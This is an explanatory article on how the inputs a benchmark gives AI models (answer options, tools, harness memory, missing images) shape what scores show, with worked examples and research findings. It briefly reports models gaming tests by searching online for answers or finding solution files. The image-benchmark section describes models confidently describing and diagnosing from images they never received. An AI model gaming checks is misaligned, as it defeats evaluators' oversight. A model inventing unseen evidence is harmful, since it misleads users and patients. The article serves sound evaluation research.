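# How a benchmark's choice of inputs shapes what it shows about AI capability

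## What does a benchmark decide when it chooses what a model may see?

An AI benchmark is a standard set of tasks, with a fixed way of marking the answers, that researchers use to measure and compare AI systems. Many current benchmarks test large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to answer questions or carry out instructions. Others test models with a narrower job, such as predicting the shape of a protein. Developers quote the results when they release a model, and buyers use them to choose between products. People often treat a score as a summary of what a model can do, as *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) observes, and base decisions about adoption and research on it.

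Each item in a benchmark is a single task. Its input is whatever the model receives before it answers, and its label is the answer that the benchmark's designers count as correct. The score summarizes the answers to all the items, most simply as the percentage that match the labels. A ranking orders methods by score, where a method can be a model, a way of training one, or a model together with the software around it.

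In an invented benchmark about water pumps, each item is a note that an inspector wrote a month before a pump broke down. The model has to name the part that failed first: bearing, seal, impeller or motor. The label is the part the repair crew replaced. Random guessing would score about 25%.

This test measures only the ability to diagnose pumps from inspectors' notes, with a list of four suspects supplied and no manual or recording of the pump running. A model's *input condition* is the exact set of information and tools it has during a test, and the designers fix it before any model runs. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a group of governments called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, places such choices in the "evaluation protocol", alongside the choice of items and the scoring rules.

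### Four kinds of input

The most obvious input is the material that the task is about. For the pumps, this is the inspector's note, and it could also include a photograph or a recording of the vibration. In other benchmarks it might be an X-ray, a stretch of DNA or a program's source code. Designers usually expect this material to carry the *predictive signal*, the information in an input that helps a model give the right answer. That expectation has to be tested, because a high score isn't enough to confirm it.

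Answer options are also information. A list of four parts rules out every other part of the pump and lets a model check each candidate against the note. The wording of the options can also give away the answer. If the designers wrote the correct option more carefully and at greater length than the wrong ones, a model could do well by picking the longest option and ignoring the note. Removing the options changes the task, because the model then has to produce the answer itself. It also makes grading harder, since "worn bearing" and "bearing race damage" may both deserve credit.

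A benchmark can also give the model background data and tools, such as the manual, the repair history of similar pumps, a calculator or a web search. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists a command line, a Python interpreter and the internet among the tools that evaluators can provide. Tools count as inputs because they determine what information the model can reach, even when the wording of the question stays the same. They can also give it too much access. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns of models that search for a benchmark's answers online or find solution files left in the test environment.

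The model's own earlier work is the input that outsiders notice least. A model may write out intermediate steps before it answers, and those steps become input for later ones. This matters most for agents, models that work through a task in many steps, calling tools and reading the results. The *harness* is the software that controls a model's inputs, memory and tools during a test. In *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines evaluating "an agent" as evaluating the harness and model together.

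Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) formalize this in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*. They write *s* for everything that has accumulated by a given step: the task, the actions so far, their results and any stored notes. The harness turns this into *c(s)*, the part it shows the model, and the model's next action depends on *c(s)* alone. Suppose an agent checks the pump's seal at step 3 and finds it sound, but the harness has dropped that finding by step 40. The agent may well check the seal again and run out of time. Someone who saw only the final score would attribute the failure to the model rather than the harness.

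### A ranking that holds in one condition

Suppose we run two methods, A and B, on the pump benchmark twice, first with only the inspector's note (input 1), then with the note and a vibration recording (input 2). These numbers are invented.

| Input condition | Score of A | Score of B | Leader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input 1: note only | 60 | 55 | A, by 5 points |
| Inputs 1 and 2: note and recording | 61 | 75 | B, by 14 points |

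A researcher who ran only the note condition would report that A is the better method. The numbers in that row are right, and the comparison was fair because both methods received the same input, but the report should specify that A is better when the note is the only input. With the recording added, B gains 20 points and A gains 1, so B scores higher. This is a *ranking reversal*, where changing the input condition changes which of two methods scores higher.

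B has the higher average over the two conditions, 65 against 60.5, but that doesn't make it the better method for every user. The average matters only to someone who expects to meet both conditions equally often, and a waterworks with no vibration sensors, for example, should choose A.

Zhang and colleagues make this precise for models and harnesses, and the same arithmetic works here. The variation among the four scores can be split into three parts: the average difference between the methods, the average difference between the input conditions, and an interaction, which is how much more the extra input helps one method than the other. In the invented table, the difference between methods accounts for about 9% of the variance, the input condition for 50% and the interaction for 41%. Zhang and colleagues point out that anyone who treats a ranking as a property of the models assumes that the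 interaction between model and harness is small compared with the difference between models. In the invented table, the interaction is more than four times as large as the difference between methods.

The table doesn't show why A gained so little. A may not process sound well, or it may have already picked up "grinding noise" from the inspectors' notes, so the recording added no new information. B's 20-point gain may have little to do with vibration. If technicians let the recorder run longer whenever a bearing sounded bad, B could identify the bad bearings from the length of the file.

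Researchers have several tools for separating such explanations. A *partial-input baseline* is a model tested with part of the input removed, to see how much of the score remains. Without the recording, B scores 55 instead of 75, and A scores 60 instead of 61. In an *ablation*, the tester removes or scrambles one input, holds the others fixed and measures the change in score. Scrambling can reveal more than removal. If the tester swaps in another pump's recording of the same length and B still scores 75, B was probably not using the vibration.

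An *evidence conflict* is a test that combines inputs pointing to different answers to find out which input the model follows. For example, it might pair a note suggesting that the seal is at fault with a recording of a failing bearing. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier or regression that a researcher trains on the model's internal representations, the numbers it computes between input and answer, to test what they encode. A probe might show that B's representations distinguish grinding from humming, but it would not show whether B uses that distinction when it answers.

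### Two opposite errors

Suppose that the clerk who compiled the pump notes filed all the seal failures on a different form, and that the form number appears at the top of each note. A model can then get every seal item right from the form number. This is a *shortcut*, a cue that predicts the benchmark's answers without the ability the benchmark is meant to measure, and it makes that ability look greater than it is. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions, such as real use. Here, the form number would not help the model with notes compiled by another clerk at another waterworks.

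Some cues are less clear-cut. Suppose the note names the site, and the water there is full of grit that wears out seals. The site name is a fair clue if a manager wants to order spare parts, but it is a shortcut if someone wants to know whether the model can diagnose a pump from its symptoms. Whether a cue counts as a shortcut therefore depends on what the test is for. Psychologists call the underlying question *construct validity*, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) explains as whether a test measures the phenomenon it is meant to measure.

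Withholding an input causes the opposite error. If B is very good at reading vibration and the benchmark supplies only notes, B scores 55 and looks mediocre. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe a group of such cases as missing enablers, where a subject fails because it did not receive something it relies on. They also describe limits on how much processing a subject can do, with the example of a student who can't solve a problem mentally but solves it at once with pen and paper. A model that has to answer immediately, without writing out its steps, is in much the same position as the student without pen and paper.

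Both errors involve a distinction from cognitive science between competence, the underlying capacity, and performance, the behavior on a given occasion. A student who cheats can perform well without competence, while one who knows the material may panic and perform badly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that an AI system's passing one test does not establish a capacity, and failing one does not prove its absence. Millière and Rathkopf complain that people who study language models mostly apply only half of this, because they are quick to question good scores but slow to question bad ones.

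An obvious worry about the withheld-input argument is that it can excuse any failure, since a model will pass if it gets enough help, such as the repair crew's report. Millière and Rathkopf offer a usable criterion for deciding which help is fair. A demand is auxiliary if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the ability being tested, and a tester may fairly relieve the model of such demands. By this criterion, a tester may provide a calculator in a test of pump diagnosis but not in a test of arithmetic. The criterion gets harder to apply as the help gets closer to the task. A hint that says "listen for grinding" does some of the diagnosis for the model, and people can reasonably disagree about how much.

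One score can contain both errors. A's 60 might include ten points from the form number and lack ten that the manual would have added. The errors would then cancel, but the 60 would still be a poor guide to how A would do at another site with the manual at hand.

### Three claims that one score has to carry

Go back to B's 75 and consider what somebody might conclude from it.

They might conclude that B can name the failing part about three times in four. The score directly supports this for pumps like those in the test, under the same input condition. A broader claim, such as "B can diagnose pumps", needs evidence that B also succeeds with new sites and new notes.

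They might conclude that the recording made the success possible. The 75 supports that only when compared with the 55, and only if nothing else changed when the recording was added. If the instructions also got longer, or B also had more time to work, those changes could explain some or all of the 20-point difference.

Or they might conclude that B recognises the sound of a worn bearing. That is a claim about mechanism, and even the comparison doesn't settle it, because B would get the same two scores if it relied on the length of the file. Investigating further requires a test with conflicting evidence, a scrambled recording or a look inside the model.

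People easily confuse these claims. Some infer a human-like mechanism from a good score, while others deny the ability because the mechanism is unlike a person's, which Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic chauvinism. In their example, a model that had memorised a table of sums would not be competent at addition, because it could not handle a new sum, whereas a model with a general procedure would be, even if no human adds that way. On this view, the mechanism matters because it determines on which cases the model will fail. That seems right, and it also explains why shortcuts are a problem, since a model that relies on a form number will fail when somebody changes the form.

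### When the score informs a decision about danger

A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether a model could contribute to serious harm. Developers or governments use the results in decisions about safeguards and release. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) is an early account of the idea. Developers would test for abilities such as attacking computer systems or helping someone acquire weapons, and use the results in deciding whether to continue training, whether and how to release the model, and how tightly to secure it. Companies have since built policies on this pattern. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), for instance, starts by identifying the levels of capability that call for protective measures.

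The judgements can be close. In its 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1, which describes the model's pre-release tests, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but that it could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. The company held this view "with some uncertainty". When a model is this near a threshold, testers could misjudge which side it falls on because they left out an input or failed to remove a shortcut.

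Evaluators worry most about scores that are too low. They use the term *elicitation* for the work of bringing out a model's full ability. Much of this work consists of changing the inputs, such as giving the model better instructions, more tools, or a harness that returns its own drafts for revision. The AI Security Institute warns that without elicitation, testers may significantly underestimate what a skilled or malicious user could get from the same model. Elicitation can also inflate scores if evaluators tune their instructions on the same items they later report results for, so the International Network advises tuning on separate items.

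*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that such tests give lower bounds on a model's abilities. Safeguards must at least match the abilities that testers have demonstrated, and nobody can be sure how much further they need to go. The argument is sound when the model succeeds by using the ability being tested. If the benchmark withholds an input, the bound still holds, but the model may be able to do much more than the test shows. If the model succeeds through a shortcut, however, its score is no longer a lower bound on the dangerous ability. For example, a model that picks the right answer about a pathogen from the wording of the options has not shown that it could help anyone in a laboratory.

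An inflated score may delay a useful model or lead to unnecessary restrictions on it, while a deflated score may lead a company to release a dangerous model with too little protection. Attackers with enough skill and money can add the manual, the tools and the saved notes that the testers left out, so the inputs an evaluator should supply depend partly on which attackers the evaluator has in mind.

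## How can we tell which input carries the signal?

The pump benchmark's scores could not show whether method B gained 20 points from the vibration or from the length of the recording. To find out, an evaluator can withhold an input, scramble it, pair it with another input that points to a different answer, or examine the numbers inside the model. Each method supports a narrower conclusion than people tend to draw from it.

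### Hypothesis-only models

The best-known partial-input baselines come from natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and then a hypothesis, and decides how they relate. The label is "entailment" if the premise makes the hypothesis definitely true, "contradiction" if it makes it definitely false, and "neutral" if the hypothesis might be true. SNLI, a Stanford dataset for this task, has about 570,000 pairs. Its makers showed online workers a photo caption as the premise and asked them to write a hypothesis for each label.

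In 2018 several groups trained classifiers on hypotheses without their premises. Nobody should be able to label a hypothesis such as "The pets are sitting on a couch" that way, but the classifiers did far better than chance. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) got 67% accuracy on SNLI with a simple text classifier, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) beat that baseline on six of ten datasets, including SNLI, where they got 69%.

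The workers' writing habits had revealed the labels. To write a contradiction quickly, they used words like "nobody" or described someone as sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. For entailment, they replaced "dog" with "animal" and "beach" with "outdoors". Neutral hypotheses tended to be longer because workers added a reason or purpose that the caption didn't mention.

Gururangan and colleagues then split the test set into easy items, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three full models scored 93% on the easy items and 73% on the hard ones, and they concluded that such models rely heavily on the give-away words. They also warned against simply deleting the easy items. Removing every contradiction that contains "no", for example, leaves the word mostly under the other two labels, which makes it a new cue.

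Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe the procedure in four steps. The evaluator chooses which part of the input to keep, removes the rest from every training and test item, trains a new model from scratch on the reduced training items, and tests it on the reduced test items. The same steps work for questions about images, with the images removed. The evaluator trains a new model so that it has a chance to learn whatever pattern the remaining part contains.

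### What a successful baseline shows

With large language models, evaluators often skip the training and leave part of the input out of the prompt. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models only the answer options from three multiple-choice benchmarks. All 12 scored well above chance, and GPT-5 got 56% on ARC, a set of grade-school science questions.

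Some of the models' success with only the answer options came from shortcuts. On a question about exothermic reactions, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked "car engine" because the other options were things found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model got the item wrong. But the models' written reasoning more often described recalling facts, ruling out false options or guessing the missing question. When a model guessed a question on ARC and then answered correctly, its guess matched the real question in meaning 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it answered wrongly. Guessing the question correctly takes some of the knowledge that the benchmark is about. Balepur and colleagues acknowledge that written reasoning is only weak evidence of how a model reached its answer, and they can't rule out that the models had seen the questions in training. Still, a high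 options-only score is not enough to show that a benchmark is broken.

A partial-input baseline can also tie with a full model while getting different cases right. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined benchmarks in which a model reads the log of an agent's failed run and must find the step that went wrong. On one of them, AFTraj, GPT-4.1 read the whole log up to each step, while a simple word classifier saw only the current step. Each found the error in 82 of 163 runs, but both found it in only 36.

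The classifier scored higher than GPT-4.1 on errors that the benchmark's makers had planted (66% against 48%), but lower on errors that agents had made themselves (20% against 55%). The two tied overall because about two-thirds of the errors in the test were planted. An evaluator who compared only the totals might have concluded that GPT-4.1 got nothing from the rest of the log.

### Measuring the signal in bits

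Accuracy is a coarse measure of what an input contributes, because a lucky guess counts as much as a confident correct answer. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) proposed a finer measure based on the probability a model assigns to the right answer.

Let Y be the label, X the input, and V the family of models that the evaluator allows. V might contain every linear classifier, or every model that somebody could produce by fine-tuning BERT, a small language model from 2018. H_V(Y) is the uncertainty about the label that remains when the best model in V has no input. H_V(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains when the best model in V has X. To calculate either one, take −log2 of the probability that the model gives to the right label, and average over items. The usable information in X is the difference:

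I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

The unit is the bit, which is the value of learning how a fair coin landed. The definition also requires that models in V be able to ignore the input, so in theory an input's average value is never negative.

Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, added a pointwise version for a single item. They fine-tune one copy of a model with the input and another with a blank in its place, then compare the probabilities that the two copies give to the right answer y:

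PVI(x→y) = log2 p(y with x) − log2 p(y without x)

Suppose a pump's seal failed. Without the inspector's note, the model gives each of the four parts a probability of 0.25. With the note, it gives the seal 0.8. The note therefore provides log2(0.8/0.25), or about 1.68 bits. An input can provide at most 2 bits on this item, which would raise the seal's probability to 1.

The pointwise value can be negative. If a confusing note lowered the seal's probability to 0.1, that note would be worth −1.32 bits. Averaging over all the items gives an estimate of I_V, which, unlike accuracy, penalizes confident mistakes. If half the notes were worth 1.68 bits and half −1.32, the average would be only 0.18 bits, although the model would name the right part half the time, twice the chance rate.

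The formula includes the model family V because information that one model can use may be useless to another. Suppose the waterworks encrypts its notes. In Claude Shannon's classical theory, the encrypted notes carry as much information about the failed part as the originals, because somebody with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. A text classifier would get almost nothing from them. If V includes every possible function, usable information equals Shannon's quantity, and with any smaller family it can be lower. Decrypting the notes adds no information in Shannon's sense but greatly increases the usable information, and a neural network does something similar when it turns an image's pixels into features. So a statement like "the note carries 1.2 bits" is incomplete without the model family, and a measurement made with a weak model is a poor guide to what a stronger one could extract.

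Ethayarajh and colleagues used BERT to measure how much usable information different parts of SNLI contain. Because the three labels are equally common, any input can provide at most about 1.58 bits of information about the label.

| What BERT received | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Premise and hypothesis | 1.19 | 1.06 | 1.31 |
| Both, with the words shuffled | 1.13 | 0.98 | 1.22 |
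| Hypothesis only | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Premise only | 0.03 | −0.02 | −0.02 |

Shuffling the words removes less than a tenth of a bit of information, which is a problem for a test of how sentences relate. The hypothesis alone provides nearly half of the total information. The premise alone provides none, as expected, because workers wrote a hypothesis for every label from each premise.

It would be a mistake to conclude that the premise doesn't matter. What it adds to the hypothesis is a separate quantity, conditional V-information, which Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, define for an input X and a baseline B that the model already has:

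I_V(X→Y|B) = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B, X)

To estimate it, a researcher trains one model on B alone and another on B and X together, then compares their performance. The hypothesis alone provides 0.57 bits, averaged over the three labels in the table, and the two sentences together provide 1.19. The premise therefore adds about 0.62 bits for a model that already has the hypothesis, more than the hypothesis provides alone.

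### Copies and combinations

Two invented cases show how badly simple tests can go wrong. In both, the label is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the model receives two inputs.

In the first case, each input is a copy of the label. In the second, each input is a random bit, and the label is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. Knowing one bit doesn't help predict the label, because the other bit is equally likely to match it or differ from it.

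| | Input 1 alone | Input 2 alone | Both inputs | What input 2 adds to input 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copies | 100% (1 bit) | 100% (1 bit) | 100% (1 bit) | 0 bits |
| Exclusive-or | 50% (0 bits) | 50% (0 bits) | 100% (1 bit) | 1 bit |

When two inputs are copies of each other, removing either one doesn't lower the model's accuracy, so an evaluator who removes them one at a time might report that neither matters, even though removing both reduces accuracy to chance. Partial copies are common in practice. For example, an inspector's note that mentions grinding overlaps with a recording of the grinding, and a protein's sequence largely determines its structure.

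With exclusive-or, an evaluator who tests each input alone would report that neither carries any signal. An evaluator who starts with both inputs and removes one at a time would see the score fall by 50 points each time. These losses add up to 100 points, but the two inputs together raised the score by only 50, so the loss from removing an input is not that input's share of the score.

The copies case assumes a model that can use either input. But a model may have learned to read only input 1, and it will fail without that input even though input 2 contains the answer. A new model trained on input 2 alone would score 100%. The results differ because removing an input from a trained model tests what that model depends on, while retraining tests what the data contains.

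The answer also depends on the model family. Logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, gets 0 bits of information about the label even from both exclusive-or inputs together, because no weighted sum of them separates the labels. A small neural network can learn the rule, as *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) notes.

*Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad and colleagues, 2024) turns these distinctions into separate tests based on conditional information. A feature is sufficient if the rest of the input adds no information to it, and necessary if it adds information to the rest. Each copy is sufficient but not necessary, while each exclusive-or bit is necessary but not sufficient. An evaluator who runs only one of the tests will misread one of these cases.

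The thorough solution is to test every combination of inputs. Two inputs need four conditions: neither, each alone, and both. But the number doubles with each added input, so ten inputs would need 1,024. In practice, evaluators have to group inputs or test only the combinations they have reason to think matter.

### What a failed baseline does not show

A benchmark can be flawed even when a partial-input baseline scores near chance. Feng and colleagues built two artificial versions of SNLI to show why.

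The first version contains three copies of each item, each with a different label and with its premise replaced by the name of that label. A hypothesis-only model can't beat chance, because it receives three identical hypotheses with three different labels. A model with the full input can read the answer in the premise.

A premise-only baseline would reveal that trick, so in the second version they split the answer between the two sentences, putting one of the code words A, C or E in the premise and one of B, D or F in the hypothesis. A with B means entailment, A with F means contradiction, and A with D means neutral. The labels are rearranged for C and E so that every code word appears equally often with every label. This is the exclusive-or problem with three labels. In the strictest version, where each item consists only of the two code words, neither a premise-only nor a hypothesis-only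 baseline can beat chance, but a model given both code words can get every item right without understanding a sentence.

They then looked for something similar in the real SNLI. A BERT classifier scored 88.3% with the full input and 70.1% with the hypothesis alone. Adding one word to the hypothesis, the last noun of the premise, raised the score to 74.6%. The hypothesis-only model had failed on 29.9% of the items, which people would have called hard. The extra word recovered 4.5 percentage points, or 15% of those items.

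For example, "The young boy is crying" contradicts a premise about a boy smiling at a camera. The model needed only the word "camera" from the premise to get this right, probably because captions that mention cameras tend to describe people smiling at them. Feng and colleagues call this an artifact because the word looks useless to a human reader. That's a little strict, since people do smile for cameras and a sensible person might use that to guess the answer. But the model got the item right without being told what the boy was doing, which is what the item is supposed to test.

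A failed baseline shows only that one kind of model, trained in one way, found no usable pattern in one part of the input. A stronger model might find one there, and the benchmark may still contain shortcuts that appear only when inputs are combined. The failure also doesn't show that a model with a high score on the full input used the intended ability.

SWAG, a benchmark about everyday situations, has wrong answers chosen to defeat partial-input and other simple classifiers. BERT, a much stronger model given the full input, then solved it easily. Feng and colleagues suggest from this that such filtering may make a dataset only hard enough to defeat the classifiers used as filters. They compare each baseline to a test of one guess about which shortcut a model might use, and nobody can list all the guesses.

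### When shuffled data makes no sense

Ablation usually starts with a model that is already trained. The usual way to scramble an input is to shuffle its values across items, so that each item gets another item's value. Each value is still realistic on its own, and the test takes little compute because the model doesn't have to be retrained.

But the combinations may be unrealistic. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a medical model that receives a patient's sex and whether the patient is pregnant. Shuffling the pregnancy column produces pregnant men. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) mentions retired children. The model was not trained on such cases and has to extrapolate, so the fall in its score partly reflects its behavior on unrealistic inputs.

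Hooker and Mentch measured how correlation between inputs distorts the rankings from shuffling, using a simulation where they knew each input's true weight. The outcome was a weighted sum of ten inputs plus a little noise, and the first five inputs had equal weight. When all the inputs were independent, shuffling ranked them correctly. They then made the first two inputs strongly correlated and kept the weights the same. With both flexible models they tried, random forests and neural networks, shuffling now ranked the correlated pair above the other three inputs of equal weight, and often above an input with a 20% larger weight. A linear model still gave the right ranking, because it extrapolates along a straight line and the true relationship was linear.

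One remedy is to remove the input and train a new model without it. Another is to restrict the shuffling. On the pump benchmark, an evaluator could swap recordings only between pumps of the same size and speed, so that no small pump gets the sound of a large one. Borgonovo and colleagues restrict the shuffling statistically by predicting each input from the others and shuffling only the part that the prediction misses. They then apply an extra transformation to keep the new values within the range of the real data.

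These remedies also change what the evaluator measures. If the evaluator shuffles only the part of an input that the other inputs can't predict, the result reflects the information that this input alone provides. For two identical copies, that is zero, so the redundancy problem returns. An honest report would include the version of the test used and the score with both inputs removed.

Deleting an input can also give a model unfamiliar data. A model that has always received a recording may behave strangely when the file is empty, and lose points for that reason alone. BERT's small drop in score on shuffled sentences is easier to interpret, because Ethayarajh and colleagues trained the model on shuffled sentences before testing it on them.

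### Setting inputs against each other

A baseline can show that a cue exists, but not whether a full model follows it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this by making the context conflict with the cues. They picked items that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had got right, since these were likely to contain give-away cues. They then rewrote the context by hand to change the correct label and left the sentence containing the cues unchanged.

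In one item, the hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original premise put her in a green field, so the label was "contradiction". In the new premise, she is crossing the Sahara on the ox, so the label changes to "entailment". A model that relied on the hypothesis alone would still answer "contradiction" and get the new item wrong.

They made 600 such items, half of them from SNLI, and tested RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, on them. For five of the six possible label changes, RoBERTa's answers matched the new premise in 76% to 90% of cases. For the sixth, from neutral to entailment, the figure was 42%, which doesn't fit the paper's summary that accuracy was consistently above 70%. A word-counting model given both sentences scored 16% on the rewritten SNLI items, so the rewriting hadn't just introduced new, easier cue words.

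This result undercuts the earlier inference that models trained on SNLI rely mostly on give-away words. RoBERTa could have scored about 70% while ignoring the premise, but it usually used the premise. It is less clear how far this extends, because the rewritten premises tend to contradict the old label plainly. A model might follow the premise when it is that obvious but rely on give-away words when it is subtle.

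Xu and Gao also found that in all but one of 311 logs from a text-game agent, the agent's written reasoning stopped at the faulty step because of how the benchmark's makers had planted the errors. Always picking the last step with reasoning would therefore be right 99.7% of the time without reading the text of any step, whereas GPT-4.1 scored 58.8%.

To test whether models used this cue, the researchers filled in plausible reasoning after the error, which moved the cue to the end of the log without moving the error. GPT-4.1 lost 4 points and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 9, but neither model changed any of its correct answers to the new last step.

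By contrast, models that the researchers had fine-tuned on the benchmark's own labels fell from scores between 99.7% and 100% by between 31 and 99 points. Yet at most 8% of their answers moved to the step where the cue now pointed. Most of the new wrong answers were other steps after the error. An evaluator who counted only the answers that moved with the cue would have missed that these models depended on it. It's safer to report both how often the answer follows the cue and how much accuracy falls.

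### Looking inside the model

To train a linear probe, a researcher first runs the model on many items and saves its representation of each one, usually from a single layer. If the probe can then predict a property of new items, a linear classifier can read that property from the model's representations. In the notation above, this measures usable information with V restricted to linear models.

A probe's failure to find a property is only weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it, because the model may store the property in a more complex form than the probe can decode. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a representation can carry a lot of information in total but very little that a linear predictor can use.

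The more common mistake is to treat a successful probe as proof that the model uses what the probe finds. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* compared models trained on tasks that required a given linguistic property, such as the tense of a verb, with models trained on tasks that did not. Probes found the property about equally well in both.

A probe's score also needs something to compare it with. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes a floor, which is how well simple inputs predict the property without the model, and a ceiling, which is how well the full input could predict it. The useful number is how far the probe gets from the floor to the ceiling:

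(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg tested this on small models that he had trained to combine the results of several studies. When he switched to data unlike the training data, the probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, where 1 would be perfect prediction. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe had recovered 78% of the available range before the switch and 82% after it. The new data contained less to find, and the models' representations still captured most of it, so the lower score did not show that the representations had got worse. Garg also rechecked four well-known studies that had reported finding, inside language models, representations of geography, the position in a game of Othello, whether a statement is true, and users' demographic traits. Some of the claims held up against a floor computed from the text alone, but the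 text itself largely explained others.

Subtracting the floor from the probe's score can also mislead. Hewitt and colleagues imagine a representation that records a word's part of speech only when the word alone is ambiguous, as with "run". Most words aren't ambiguous, so a probe on this representation would do worse than one that saw only the word. The subtraction would then give a negative number, even though the representation contains exactly the information that the word alone doesn't provide. They instead give the probe both the word and the representation. Doing this with RoBERTa, they found that information about part of speech from the surrounding sentence lasted into much deeper layers than the simple subtraction had suggested.

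To show that a model uses a piece of information, a researcher has to change that information inside the model and see whether the answer changes. The researcher can erase it from the model's representation or swap in part of the representation of a different item. Both methods require access to the model's internals. Outside evaluators often have only a company's public interface, so they are limited to what they can learn by changing the inputs.

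## Can models pass image tests without the images?

The partial-input baselines of the previous section are easy to run on image benchmarks, because the picture is usually a separate file that an evaluator can leave out. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested four multimodal models without the images: GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro.

The researchers used six benchmarks. MMMU-Pro covers 30 academic subjects. Video-MMMU and Video-MME have questions about video frames, VQA-RAD about radiology images, MicroVQA about microscope images, and MedXpertQA-MM about clinical cases. The models answered the questions once with the images and once without. The prompts stayed the same, so the second run still included instructions to answer "based on the microscopy image" when there was no image.

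Without the images, the models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on average. The figure ranged from 60% to 99% across individual benchmarks, and the medical benchmarks were towards the top of that range.

The models rarely mentioned that an image was missing. Asadi and colleagues use the word *mirage* for a confident description of an image the model never received. To measure how common mirages are, they wrote 200 questions about nonexistent images. Every model they tested produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. For example, Gemini 3 Pro gave the text of a Texas license plate and a count of 98 people in a crowd. When they added a routine instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most models' rates rose to between 90% and 100%.

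Answering without the image could do harm outside a test. When Gemini 3 Pro was asked repeatedly for a diagnosis from a missing medical image, it often gave a serious condition such as melanoma or a heart attack. A patient whose photograph failed to upload might get a diagnosis instead of a request to send it again.

### Correcting the score for lucky guesses

Asadi and colleagues summarize the benchmark results with a *mirage score*:

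mirage score = (accuracy without images / accuracy with images) × 100%

This ratio counts lucky guesses as accuracy the model kept without the images. Suppose every question has four options and a model scores 60% with the images. Without them, it gets nothing useful from the text, so it guesses at random and scores 25%. Its mirage score is 25/60, or 42%. A worse model that scored 30% with the images would get a mirage score of 83% from the same random guessing.

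Subtracting chance from both accuracies fixes this:

(accuracy without images − chance) / (accuracy with images − chance)

Both models now get zero. The paper gives enough detail to apply the correction to three of the real models on MMMU-Pro, where the questions had four options.

| Model | With images | Without images | Mirage score | Corrected for chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 73% | 57% |
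| GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 45% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 55% | 35% |

The effect shrinks but remains large, which is more striking because MMMU-Pro's makers had already removed questions that text-only models could answer. The correction matters even more for VQA-RAD, where all the questions are yes-or-no. A model that scores 80% with images and guesses at random without them gets a mirage score of about 63%.

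Asadi and colleagues also state that, for every model and benchmark, the accuracy without images was greater than the accuracy the images added, but their counts for Gemini 3 Pro don't fit this. It answered 335 of MicroVQA's 1,042 questions correctly without images, or 32%, and scored 68.8% with them, so the images added about 37 points. On MedXpertQA-MM it scored 37.9% without images, and they added 39.9 points. These counts may come from a separate run. Of the three models, Gemini 3 Pro scored highest with images and lowest without them on all three benchmarks that have counts, so its lead doesn't seem to come from exploiting the text better.

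### A text-only model that beat the radiologists

Asadi and colleagues trained a model on text alone to see how much information about the answers the text contains. They used ReXVQA, a benchmark with about 696,000 four-option questions on chest X-rays from four American health systems. They started with a text-only version of Qwen 2.5 that has 3 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Some of the multimodal models they compared it with had hundreds of billions of parameters.

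They fine-tuned the small model on 100,000 of the public training questions, with the images removed, and tested it on held-out questions. It scored higher than all the multimodal models in the comparison and beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that described what the X-rays supposedly showed, and some were indistinguishable from the benchmark's own. Memorization is an unlikely explanation, since this version of Qwen came out about nine months before ReXVQA.

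The result shows that ReXVQA's questions and answer options contain enough information for a model to outscore radiologists without seeing the images. The model may be relying partly on real medical knowledge, such as which conditions are common, and partly on patterns in how the benchmark's makers worded the questions or came up with the wrong answers to include. A high score on ReXVQA is therefore not enough to show that a model can read an X-ray.

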